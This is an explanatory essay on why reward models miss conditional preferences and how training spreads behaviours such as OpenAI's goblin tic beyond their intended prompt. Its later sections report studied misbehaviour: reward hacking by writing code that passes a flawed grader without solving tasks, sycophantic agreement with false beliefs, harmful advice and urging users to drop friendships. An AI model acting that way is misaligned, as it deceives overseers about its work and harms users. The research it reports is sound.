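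This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the model pays too little attention to the context. The response received only 6–20%, and in most layers no more than the context did. The marker between the two comes after the whole context, so the network can store a summary of the context there and use that instead of attending to the context directly. The paper also reports that the model attends more to the context on comparisons it gets right. However, the plotted shares add up to about one for both right and wrong comparisons, so they show how attention was distributed within the context, not how much the context received. When the model was wrong, a larger share went to the last tenth of the context.

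One of the paper's hand-made cases fits the milder reading fairly well. A user says early on that they need a laptop mainly for work, and at the end asks for models suited to the office. A reply that lists gaming laptops scores 1.52. When the researchers shortened the last message to a request for a few more laptops and left the early message unchanged, the same bad reply scored 2.36, as one would expect if the score depends on the last message and hardly at all on earlier ones. But this is weak evidence, because raw scores are only meaningful when compared with those of other replies to the same prompt.

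The most direct evidence is in the paper's appendix, which uses a dataset from Pitis and colleagues where the same two responses appear under two scenarios with opposite labels. When the scenario changed, the reward model switched to the right response in 19% of cases and still preferred the same response in the other 81%. Independent random choices would get both scenarios right 25% of the time, so the model's preference is tied to the response and is not just noisy.

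That result holds wherever the relevant text appears in a conversation. But it comes from a single model, which was trained on ordinary preference data, where the same pair of responses rarely appears with opposite labels, and tested on unfamiliar scenarios. It is good evidence that reward models don't learn conditions from such data, but little evidence about whether they could learn them from better data.

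### Why relevance is not enough

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model with high benchmark scores, by replacing the prompt in each comparison with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gap in reward between the two responses stayed centred on its original value. This held on two datasets that were part of the model's training data.

A reward model isn't always wrong to keep the same gap between W and N after the prompt is swapped. If the new prompt asks when the Haitian Revolution began, both responses are useless, and it is hard to say what the gap between them should be. But if the original gap had depended much on the prompt, it would probably have changed more after the swap.

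Newer evidence seems at first to contradict this. *Poolwise* (2026) scores the same response under different prompts. Released reward models scored the response higher under its original prompt than under the substitutes in 94–97% of cases. When a fixed reply replaced the real response, the original prompt beat random substitutes only 19–21% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. The models' scores therefore depend on whether the response fits the prompt, not just on the prompt itself.

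Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose its score is g(y) + m(x, y), where m measures how well the response matches the topic of the prompt. W and N match the paracetamol question equally well, so m cancels out of the gap between their scores. It also cancels under the question about Haiti, which both answers match equally badly. A reward model can therefore be good at detecting irrelevant answers and still produce the same gap between W and N for lay users and clinicians. To reflect the condition, the score needs a term whose difference between W and N depends on the prompt.

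Stating a condition plainly does not ensure that a judge applies it, even when the judge is a full language model that can follow written instructions. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave such judges a written criterion for each comparison. In some cases, the right answer under the criterion conflicted with the judge's preference without it. Accuracy was lower in these cases than in the others, by 26.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are old, and the conflicting cases may also be harder for other reasons. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, leaves the condition implicit. Each prompt describes a scenario that suits one of four styles of answer, without naming the style.

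### Separating the prompt-free part

Mao and colleagues first measure the fault so that they can repair it during training. They do this by splitting each reward gap into prompt-free and prompt-related parts. The prompt-free gap is roughly the preference the reward model would have if it didn't know the prompt.

Computing it by averaging each response's score over many prompts can go badly wrong, because scores under different prompts don't share a common scale. In the paper's example, one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the other scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first response has the higher average, 1,000 versus 0.999, even though the second is better on 99.9% of prompts.

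Mao and colleagues average preferences instead. They define the prompt-free gap as the number d that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) − d ) = ½

Subtracting d removes the reward model's overall preference, so any remaining preference must come from the prompt. The left-hand side always decreases as d increases, so the equation has exactly one solution, which a binary search finds.

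The invented scores from the first section, where W leads by 3 for lay users and trails by 1 for clinicians, show how this works. All the scores lie between −1 and 2, so d must lie between −3 and 3. With equal weight on the two prompts, the search goes:

| Trial value of d | Average preference for W after subtracting d | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | Too high, so raise d |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | Too low, so lower d |
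| 0.75 | 0.53 | Too high, so raise d |

The result is d = 1. The prompt-related gaps are then 3 − 1 = 2 for lay users and −1 − 1 = −2 for clinicians, which match the conditional parts used to construct the example.

The result depends on which prompts are averaged and how they are weighted. If lay users get 90% of the weight, d rises to about 2.79, and the reward model's preference for W appears mostly prompt-free, even though its scores haven't changed. In principle, each prompt should be weighted by how likely it is to have produced those two responses. Developers can calculate this probability when their own language model wrote the responses. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts.

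This shortcut is a problem for measuring conditions because a random sample of prompts will almost never include the same paracetamol question from a clinician. A reward model might prefer W for every paracetamol question and have no preference between the two responses under any other prompt. The method would count this preference as prompt-related, even though it doesn't depend on who is asking. To measure the effect of a particular condition, the developers would have to add matched prompts to the pool themselves.

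### Training on comparisons with small prompt-free gaps

Developers can use the split to choose which comparisons to train on. Each gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. If the prompt-free part is large and positive, the reward model could get the comparison right without the prompt, and further training on it tends to strengthen the model's reliance on the response alone. If that part is small or negative, judging the responses alone doesn't give the right answer, and an update either strengthens the prompt-related part or weakens the existing bias.

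At each step, the method therefore updates the reward model only on comparisons whose prompt-free gap is below a threshold. It puts the others back for later, up to a limited number of times, because they may become useful as the model changes. To set the threshold, it sorts recent gaps into two clusters and keeps a moving average of the boundary between them.

In the 900/100 example, a reward model that always favours W by 2.20 has a prompt-free gap of +2.20 on every lay comparison and −2.20 on every clinician comparison. The method would start with the clinician comparisons and so make the training mix more balanced, which is a good reason to think it can help with conditions. But a mislabelled comparison also tends to have a negative prompt-free gap, so the method may give extra weight to errors.

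Mao and colleagues tested the method on a version of SHP, a public preference dataset, that they deliberately skewed so that the longer response was preferred in 80% of comparisons. A rule that always favours the longer response by one fixed reward gap can reach a loss of 0.500 on this data. Under standard training, a small Llama model quickly learned to prefer longer responses. Selecting comparisons by their prompt-free gap limited this preference and raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%.

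Another of the researchers' datasets comes closer to a real condition. For a random half of SHP, they copied each comparison, swapped its label, and added an instruction to the copy's prompt to make the response as long or as short as possible, whichever justified the new label. The same two responses then appeared with opposite labels under different prompts, which is advisable given the earlier arithmetic.

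With standard training, the response-only part dominated the reward gap and favoured the responses that people had originally rejected. The model averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 51.6% with selection and 52.0% for a model trained on the original comparisons alone. Opposite labels make the condition necessary for a low loss, but they don't guarantee that a small model will learn it cleanly.

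Selection also worked partly because it favoured the original comparisons, which were harder to learn than the added ones. Encouragingly, both kinds of comparison ended up with mostly positive prompt-related gaps. But RewardBench doesn't test whether the reward model follows the length instruction, so the recovery from 46.4% to 51.6% is evidence that the model was damaged less, not that it learned the condition.

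Selection produced large gains on ordinary data. With 300,000 comparisons from a public collection, it raised the RewardBench average from 0.72 to 0.82 for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and from 0.66 to 0.75 for a Mistral model with seven billion. A competing method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data reached 0.77 and 0.70. Using SHP reward models to choose the training pairs for DPO also raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 30.5% to 40.6%.

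Finding a pair's prompt-free gap takes extra computation, since the reward model has to score the pair under several prompts. The paper also warns that dividing the gap into a sum may not suit every model. In a simulation where the true reward was a product of a prompt-related part and a length term, the split was inaccurate, but most comparisons in which the shorter response won still had smaller estimated gaps. That is accurate enough for choosing what to train on, but not for using the prompt-related part as the reward itself, which the paper advises against.

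### Directing attention to the relevant text

Dou and colleagues' own fix, AttnRM, acts on the reward model's attention weights. The context is split into tenths, and a language model marks those relevant to choosing between the responses. A new term in the training loss then encourages the reward model to attend to the marked text. A second term penalises it for concentrating on a few words there, which would otherwise be an easy way to satisfy the first.

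On four sets of comparisons unlike the training data, AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.7%. The researchers also trained a policy against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses. The AttnRM policy won 38% of comparisons and lost 22% on helpfulness, and won 62% and lost 29% on summarisation, where the response has to reflect a long text. Both added terms contributed to the improvement, but setting the attention term too high worsened results because the reward model then assessed the response itself less thoroughly.

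AttnRM could help when a condition is buried in a long conversation. If the language model marks the sentence about being a ward pharmacist, training makes the reward model attend to it. But the reward model might attend to the sentence and still raise or lower the scores of W and N together, leaving the gap between them unchanged. It still has to learn from the labels which answer the sentence favors, so the 900/100 problem remains. The method also concentrates on contexts longer than 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and would do little for a short prompt that states the condition in half a sentence.

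The paper does not report the obvious test, which is to run AttnRM on the pairs with opposite labels, where the standard model failed 81% of the time. In one example, the researchers altered a conversation about plant-based diets so that the user's last question was about reducing environmental impact. The score for the old reply about meal preparation fell from 2.89 to 1.57 under AttnRM, compared with 3.06 to 2.91 under the standard model. This example tests relevance, which a model can judge well without learning any condition.

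### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, assume that it should be possible to infer a prompt from a response that serves its intent. They represent each prompt as a list of numbers taken from inside a language model and train a simple decoder to predict those numbers from the response, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Whatever the four responses have in common probably reflects the prompt, while differences in length or tone should average out.

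The decoder's error then enters the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k( e⁺ − e⁻ ) )

Here e⁺ and e⁻ are the reconstruction errors for the preferred and rejected responses, and k is their weight. If the preferred response gives a better reconstruction, the added term is negative, and the reward model has to learn a wider gap between the two rewards to compensate. This subtracts k times the error from the reward the model would otherwise learn.

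Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. In tests with rewritten answers, the standard reward model chose a shortened answer over a padded version of the same answer only 24.6% of the time. With the decoder, this rose to 48.0%, which is close to chance. When both answers were long and one drifted slightly off topic, the standard model chose the on-topic answer exactly half the time, and the new model chose it 64.2% of the time.

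So the method weakens the preference for length and improves relevance. It is much less promising for conditions stated in the prompt. W and N both suggest a question about paracetamol doses, so their errors should be similar. The decoder also can't generally identify the responses people prefer. It chose original answers over padded or flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time, but it chose preferred responses over rejected ones 48.7% of the time, no better than chance.

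The theory behind the method also assumes that features such as length and tone are independent of what the user wants. A condition breaks that assumption. For example, a clinician wants a short answer because they are a clinician, and a user who chose a playful personality wants a playful tone. The decoder averages out stylistic differences between responses, so it may discard the differences that determine whether a response meets the condition.

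Harmful requests cause a related problem because the right response may be a refusal, which the decoder treats as off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore turn off the extra term in the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training data. Even so, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

### Training on ties

The fourth repair adds comparisons that have no right answer. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study features that accompany better responses but do not make them better. They analyse DPO with a simplified policy whose implied reward is a weighted sum of features. A spurious feature gains weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it tends to occur together with a feature that matters. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove this weight, because the larger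 dataset would contain the same correlation.

Their remedy is tie training. Developers collect pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in features that shouldn't matter, then assign the labels at random. On such a pair, the expected loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is zero, so training shrinks the weight on whatever distinguishes the responses. Features that both responses share equally keep their weight because they don't affect the gap.

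In the simplest case, the remaining weight on the unwanted features is at most

αλ / ( αλ + (1 − α)s² )

times its original size. α is the share of ordinary comparisons in the mix, λ measures how much the unwanted features vary within ordinary comparisons, and s² measures how much they vary within ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and s² is five times λ, the weight falls to at most 37.5% of what it was.

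Moya and colleagues tested this on invented hotel recommendations. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age and lobby size were only correlated with those factors in the training data.

| Test data | Standard DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

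Ties made the model much more robust without worsening its performance on familiar data. But the theory assumes that changing an unwanted feature never changes what people prefer. That may be true of the size of a lobby, but it isn't true of the warning in W, which lay users need and clinicians would rather be without. If a developer treated W and N as a tie for everyone, training would push the gap between their rewards towards zero for lay users too, removing a preference that protects them.

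The same objection applies to methods that remove a named bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* trains the reward model's score to carry as much information as possible about people's preferences and as little as possible about length, flattery or format. This is useful when developers want to reduce a measured bias everywhere. If long answers are better for some users and short ones for others, and the two effects roughly cancel out, the method may leave that condition intact, but it does not teach the reward model which length suits which users.

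Ties could be more useful for teaching a reward model a condition if developers used them only where the condition does not hold. The user who wants no emojis in emails to the boss may have no view on emojis elsewhere. Suppose half of the comparisons are emails to the boss, where the version without emojis always wins, and half are other messages, where the labels are random. A response-only score would match the label 75% of the time, with an average loss of 0.562. A reward model that used the condition could lower the average loss to 0.347, with almost no loss on the emails and 0.693 on the ties. Moya and colleagues did not test ties this way. The advantage of 0.215 is much smaller than the 0.693 available when the preference reverses, but it means the reward model can still lower its loss by learning where the instruction stops applying.

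## How policy training carries a behaviour past its condition

If the reward favours a behaviour where the condition holds and is neutral everywhere else, training would ideally change the policy only where the condition holds. In practice, it often changes the policy elsewhere too.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the fullest account of this happening in a deployed assistant. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and until March 2026 one option was "Nerdy". Its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) described a nerdy, playful and wise mentor and asked for playful language. OpenAI trained its models for this personality with a reward that it applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward was limited to the intended condition.

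After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming then, but both words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI broke the figures down by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as in all other responses ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78).

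OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. OpenAI had wanted the Nerdy reward to encourage playfulness, but had unknowingly made it favour these words as well. The reward tended to score outputs containing them higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That explained the mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not those without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

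A habit can spread like this and still look confined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that goblins first appear in 0.78% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of others, and that training makes them ten times as common everywhere. They now appear in 7.8% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of others. The ratio is still 78, and almost anyone looking at the totals would conclude that the problem is limited to Nerdy responses.

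Figures from live traffic suggest a more uneven spread. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which draws on OpenAI's charts, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The two released models had different training and different users, so these figures may not match what OpenAI saw within training. They do suggest that the habit spread most to the personalities most like Nerdy.

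A behaviour can also spread past its condition through reused outputs. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the next model learns to imitate them. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and on further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. If a output is reused without its Nerdy prompt, the condition is missing from the data, just as it is when nobody records which user a labeller had in mind. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the prompts. It also does not describe a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much came directly from reinforcement learning.

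OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped, as expected, since two-thirds of them had come from Nerdy. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy excluded from the comparison. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

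A habit this rare is easy to miss in a small test. If it appears in one response in a thousand, fifty responses will contain no trace of it 95% of the time. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's explanation, reports that the model-comparison site LM Arena had seen the rise in its own traffic, where no anti-goblin instruction was in place. The blogger then asked several GPT models a few short questions, ten times each, and got few goblins. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The blogger took this as evidence that preference training was not the cause, but later added a concession and a link to OpenAI's post.

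### Why a reward under one prompt changes responses to another

A toy model shows how this can happen without any error in where the reward applies. Let the log-odds of mentioning a goblin be

s = a + k·b under the Nerdy prompt, and s = a under any other prompt

Here a is a weight that the policy uses for every prompt, b is a weight that matters only under Nerdy, and k is how strongly the Nerdy prompt engages b. Training rewards goblins only under Nerdy. Gradient methods change each weight in proportion to its influence on the log-odds of goblins, so a small update raises a by δ and b by kδ. The log-odds then rise by (1 + k²)δ under Nerdy and by δ everywhere else.

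| k | Rise elsewhere, as a share of the rise under Nerdy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 10% |

When a behaviour is rare, equal increases in log-odds produce nearly equal relative increases in frequency, so OpenAI's observation corresponds to a small k. The 78-fold difference between Nerdy and the rest can come from the starting value of b, which doesn't affect how the update divides.

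A real network has billions of weights and no neat split between shared and local ones, but the toy model still shows why a neutral reward outside the condition is not enough. Where the reward gap is zero, the reward doesn't push in either direction, so it doesn't bring *a* back down. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model does pull back, but only on training prompts, and developers keep it weak so that the policy can learn.

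### How a slight tilt in the reward grows

Spread explains where a behaviour appears, but how common it becomes there depends on how training amplifies small differences in reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this amplification for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Agreeing with users is often right, on the condition that they are correct, but a sycophantic assistant agrees even when they are wrong.

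Take one prompt, and let g(y) be 1 if response y shows the behaviour and 0 if not. In the notation used earlier, where β is the price of moving away from the starting model, the ideal policy satisfies

change in the rate of the behaviour = Cov( g, e^(r/β) ) / M

The covariance is over the starting model's own responses to that prompt, and M is the average of e^(r/β) over the same responses. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in responses with high values of e^(r/β). For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

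change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / M

where p is the starting rate, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among responses that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average among those that don't. If the starting model never agrees with a particular falsehood, p is 0 and training has nothing to amplify.

When training is gentle (a large β), whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends only on whether responses that show it have a higher or lower average reward than those that don't. Harder training gives more weight to rare, very high scores, which can reverse the result. Suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Every correction scores 0.5. Nine in ten of the agreeing responses score 0, but the rest are charming enough to score 3. Agreement averages 0.3, so gentle training makes it less common, while hard enough training makes it more common.

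| β | m₁ | m₀ | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 19.7% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 1.65 | 30.6% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 2.72 | 79.1% |

The same reward reduces sycophancy slightly under gentle training and nearly quadruples it under hard training. A developer who checks only average scores would expect the wrong outcome in two of the three cases.

Shapira and colleagues trace the mean gap to the labels. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one are positive. The reward can therefore favour correction on average even if labellers usually choose agreement. For example, if they choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09.

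To see how often real rewards favour agreeing with a mistaken user, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreement had the higher average score. They then sampled several ordinary responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the average had favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

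Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate is

λ = β log( m₁ / m₀ ), or 0 if that is negative

In the example, λ is about 0.57 at β = 1 and about 1.36 at β = 0.5. The corrected policy is the one that meets this limit while staying closest to the policy training would otherwise have produced. A separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so they also derive a version with a single λ for all false-belief prompts. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite earlier work in which penalising agreement when choosing among sampled responses reduced sycophancy.

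The penalty for agreeing with mistaken users should apply only when the user is wrong, so someone has to detect those cases during training. Even with a perfect detector, I think the penalty could change how the model responds to users who are right, just as a reward for goblins can affect behaviour outside Nerdy.

A blunter version penalises a trait wherever it appears. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, including one they called "Goblin Weave". They rewrote 5% of the fine-tuning examples to show the trait, and in 5% of the comparisons used for DPO they made it what distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one. That was enough for the trait to show up on general test prompts. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward reduced it substantially. Filtering out the words that expressed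 it was less reliable for diffuse traits, though mentions of goblins are about the easiest case for a filter. Penalising a trait everywhere is suitable when nobody wants it, but if some users did ask for the behaviour, the penalty would remove it for them too.

The factor p(1 − p) also shows why reusing outputs matters. Suppose one round of training multiplies the odds of a goblin by five, and fine-tuning on the results makes the new rate the starting point for the next round. A goblin rate of one response in 1,000 then rises to about 0.5% after one round, 2.4% after two and 11% after three.

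But the covariance formula and the exact solution behind it both predict that goblins will not increase under prompts where the reward was neutral. Explaining why they increase anyway requires a theory of what different prompts share inside the model.

### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when it has no special instructions, and that this persona also influences its responses under every other persona. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads. If the prompt is more distant, which corresponds to a large k in the toy model, the change is local and the behaviour doesn't spread.

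Researchers began by testing how far an instruction can override a default. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. With a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. OpenAI's instruction to Codex relies on the same kind of override.

For the main test they used 15 system prompts, ranging from "You are a helpful assistant" through an angel and a merchant to a string of random text. Under each prompt they trained four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, confirming a user's arithmetic, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem (a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task). With two models, Qwen3-4B and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, that makes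 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they computed

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

leaving out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. For instance, Qwen3-4B trained to mention goblins as a "helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points.

They measured each prompt's distance from the default prompt before any of this training. They ran each model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged its internal activations at the last input position, which gave one vector per prompt. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between a prompt's vector and the default's, averaged over the middle layers.

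More distant prompts did give narrower behaviours. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama. Rank correlations were lower (0.60 and 0.47), so distance is only a rough guide to which of two prompts will leak more. Zhao and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how far a behaviour will spread. The prompts also differ in ways other than distance. Three of them nearly instruct the model to show one of the trained behaviours (one tells it to keep its reasoning short), and a model may associate a behaviour with such a prompt because the prompt explains it.

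The researchers also used activation patching to find where the trained behaviours reside. They ran a fine-tuned model and, at a single layer, replaced some of its activations with the original model's. If a behaviour weakened, it depended on the activations they had replaced. Narrow behaviours depended more on the positions holding the system prompt, while broad ones depended more on the short header that comes before every response, whatever the system prompt. In a model that had learned reward hacking as a "helpful assistant", patching the header at one middle layer cut the hacking from 72% to 46%. This intervention on the finished model supports the split between shared and local parts, but it doesn't establish that distance from the default decides which part training will change.

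### Moving a prompt closer to the default

Experiments that change the model before training address that question more directly. In one set, Zhao and colleagues first trained a behaviour with no system prompt, then trained it again under another prompt. The narrowness of goblin mentions fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, and the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 51.0 to 5.8.

These falls look more impressive than they are, because the first stage had already taught the behaviour everywhere. The rates under prompts that the second stage did not use make this clear:

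| Behaviour | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

For the goblin behaviour, the second stage produced almost no leakage by itself, but after the first stage it added more than 21 points under prompts it was not trained on. For reward hacking, it added only 6.5 points. Pairs of different behaviours give cleaner evidence, because the first stage cannot have taught the second behaviour directly. Training the goblin behaviour first cut the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 points to 7.4.

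In the first stage of another set of experiments, the researchers trained the model to respond to web text under one system prompt as it normally would under another. This stage taught no target behaviour. Much of this work used a "playful mentor" prompt, the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

| First stage | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
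|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated personas | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default brought the playful prompt closest to the default and made all three behaviours spread most. This is good evidence that a model's earlier training can determine how far a later behaviour spreads. There is weaker evidence that the cause is the distance between the playful prompt and the default. Training on two unrelated personas barely changed that distance but still lowered the narrowness of sycophancy by 9 points, and the competitor row has a larger distance than the amnesiac row but lower goblin narrowness.

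Goblins trained under Nerdy's own opening line mostly stayed within that condition, with a narrowness of 61.9 points, but OpenAI's did not. The measure may explain part of this difference. If goblins elsewhere go from 0.01% of responses to 0.4%, they become 40 times as common, but narrowness drops by less than half a point, so OpenAI's goblins might also have counted as narrow. The training also differed greatly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on large models that had been through many earlier stages, while all 120 of these models learned from examples, in one pass, through a small set of added weights.

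A persona can also introduce behaviours that nobody trained. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone changed little. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on only the duck-style explanations, the models also began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Merely requesting the duck style in a system prompt led one model to discourage friendships in 45% of its responses to questions designed to elicit that behaviour. Because this spread is between behaviours rather than between prompts, keeping a personality inside its condition would not prevent it.

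### Holding the default in place

If behaviours spread by changing the default persona, a developer can try to keep that persona fixed. Zhao and colleagues' method, persona-preserving regularization, trains the behaviour under its own prompt and adds a penalty for changing the model's responses under the default prompt:

loss = training loss under the chosen prompt + KL( starting model ‖ trained model ) under the default prompt

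KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced in the first section. In the toy model, this penalty keeps *a* fixed, so training has to change *b* instead.

They tested it in the hardest setting, with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt:

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
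|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The behaviour remained where the researchers trained it and mostly disappeared elsewhere, including under prompts that the penalty never covered. Adding the original model's responses to the default prompt as training examples worked about as well as the penalty.

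Marking the training examples without adding the penalty does much less to confine the behaviour. In a related test, the researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice, with the same random code in every system prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 60.7% of the time with the code and 49.3% without it. The penalty lowered the rate without the code to 4.6% and left the rate with it almost unchanged.

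Zhao and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems using a flawed grader, which gave full marks to any solution that supplied its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. They then tested the model under four system prompts, one of which told it not to exploit the grader.

| Training | Reward hacking across the four prompts | Accuracy across the four prompts |
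|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 23.3–45.1% | 37.8–40.0% |
| With the persona-preserving penalty | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

The ordinary penalty, which keeps responses to the training prompt close to what they were before training, also stopped the hacking but lost most of the accuracy gain. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. Under standard training, the model hacked as often with the prompt that forbade hacking (53.6%) as with the other prompts.

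The result is less encouraging for someone who wants to keep a conditional behaviour, though, because the hacking vanished under the training prompt too. The penalty prevented the behaviour rather than confining it to that prompt. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy happens to try, and that the penalty made the exploit too rare to be reinforced. That is ideal when the behaviour is cheating, but if it were the playfulness that Nerdy users had asked for, the same penalty might keep the policy from learning it at all. The evidence that the method can teach a behaviour while confining it comes from the supervised experiments.

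The method also needs a default prompt under which the condition doesn't hold. A personality setting fits this requirement well, but the paracetamol question doesn't, because a pharmacist and a parent may both use the assistant under its default prompt and differ in what they tell it. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to contexts that are only implied in a conversation. C3PO, a method from Stephan and colleagues covered in a later section, also preserves responses to prompts outside the condition, but identifies those prompts by their content.

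### When the policy learns the wrong boundary

A policy can limit a behaviour to certain contexts and still get those contexts wrong. Much of the evidence comes from inoculation, in which developers deliberately tie an unwanted behaviour to a condition. In inoculation prompting, every training example that contains the unwanted behaviour includes an instruction asking for it, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The developers drop the instruction before release, hoping the model has learned to misbehave only when told to.

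O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to mark the condition more clearly with a word that had no prior meaning. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave in a "quarantine" mode marked by that token and behave normally outside it. Next, they fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sporting advice, with a system prompt indicating that the mode was on. Under a plain prompt, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents.

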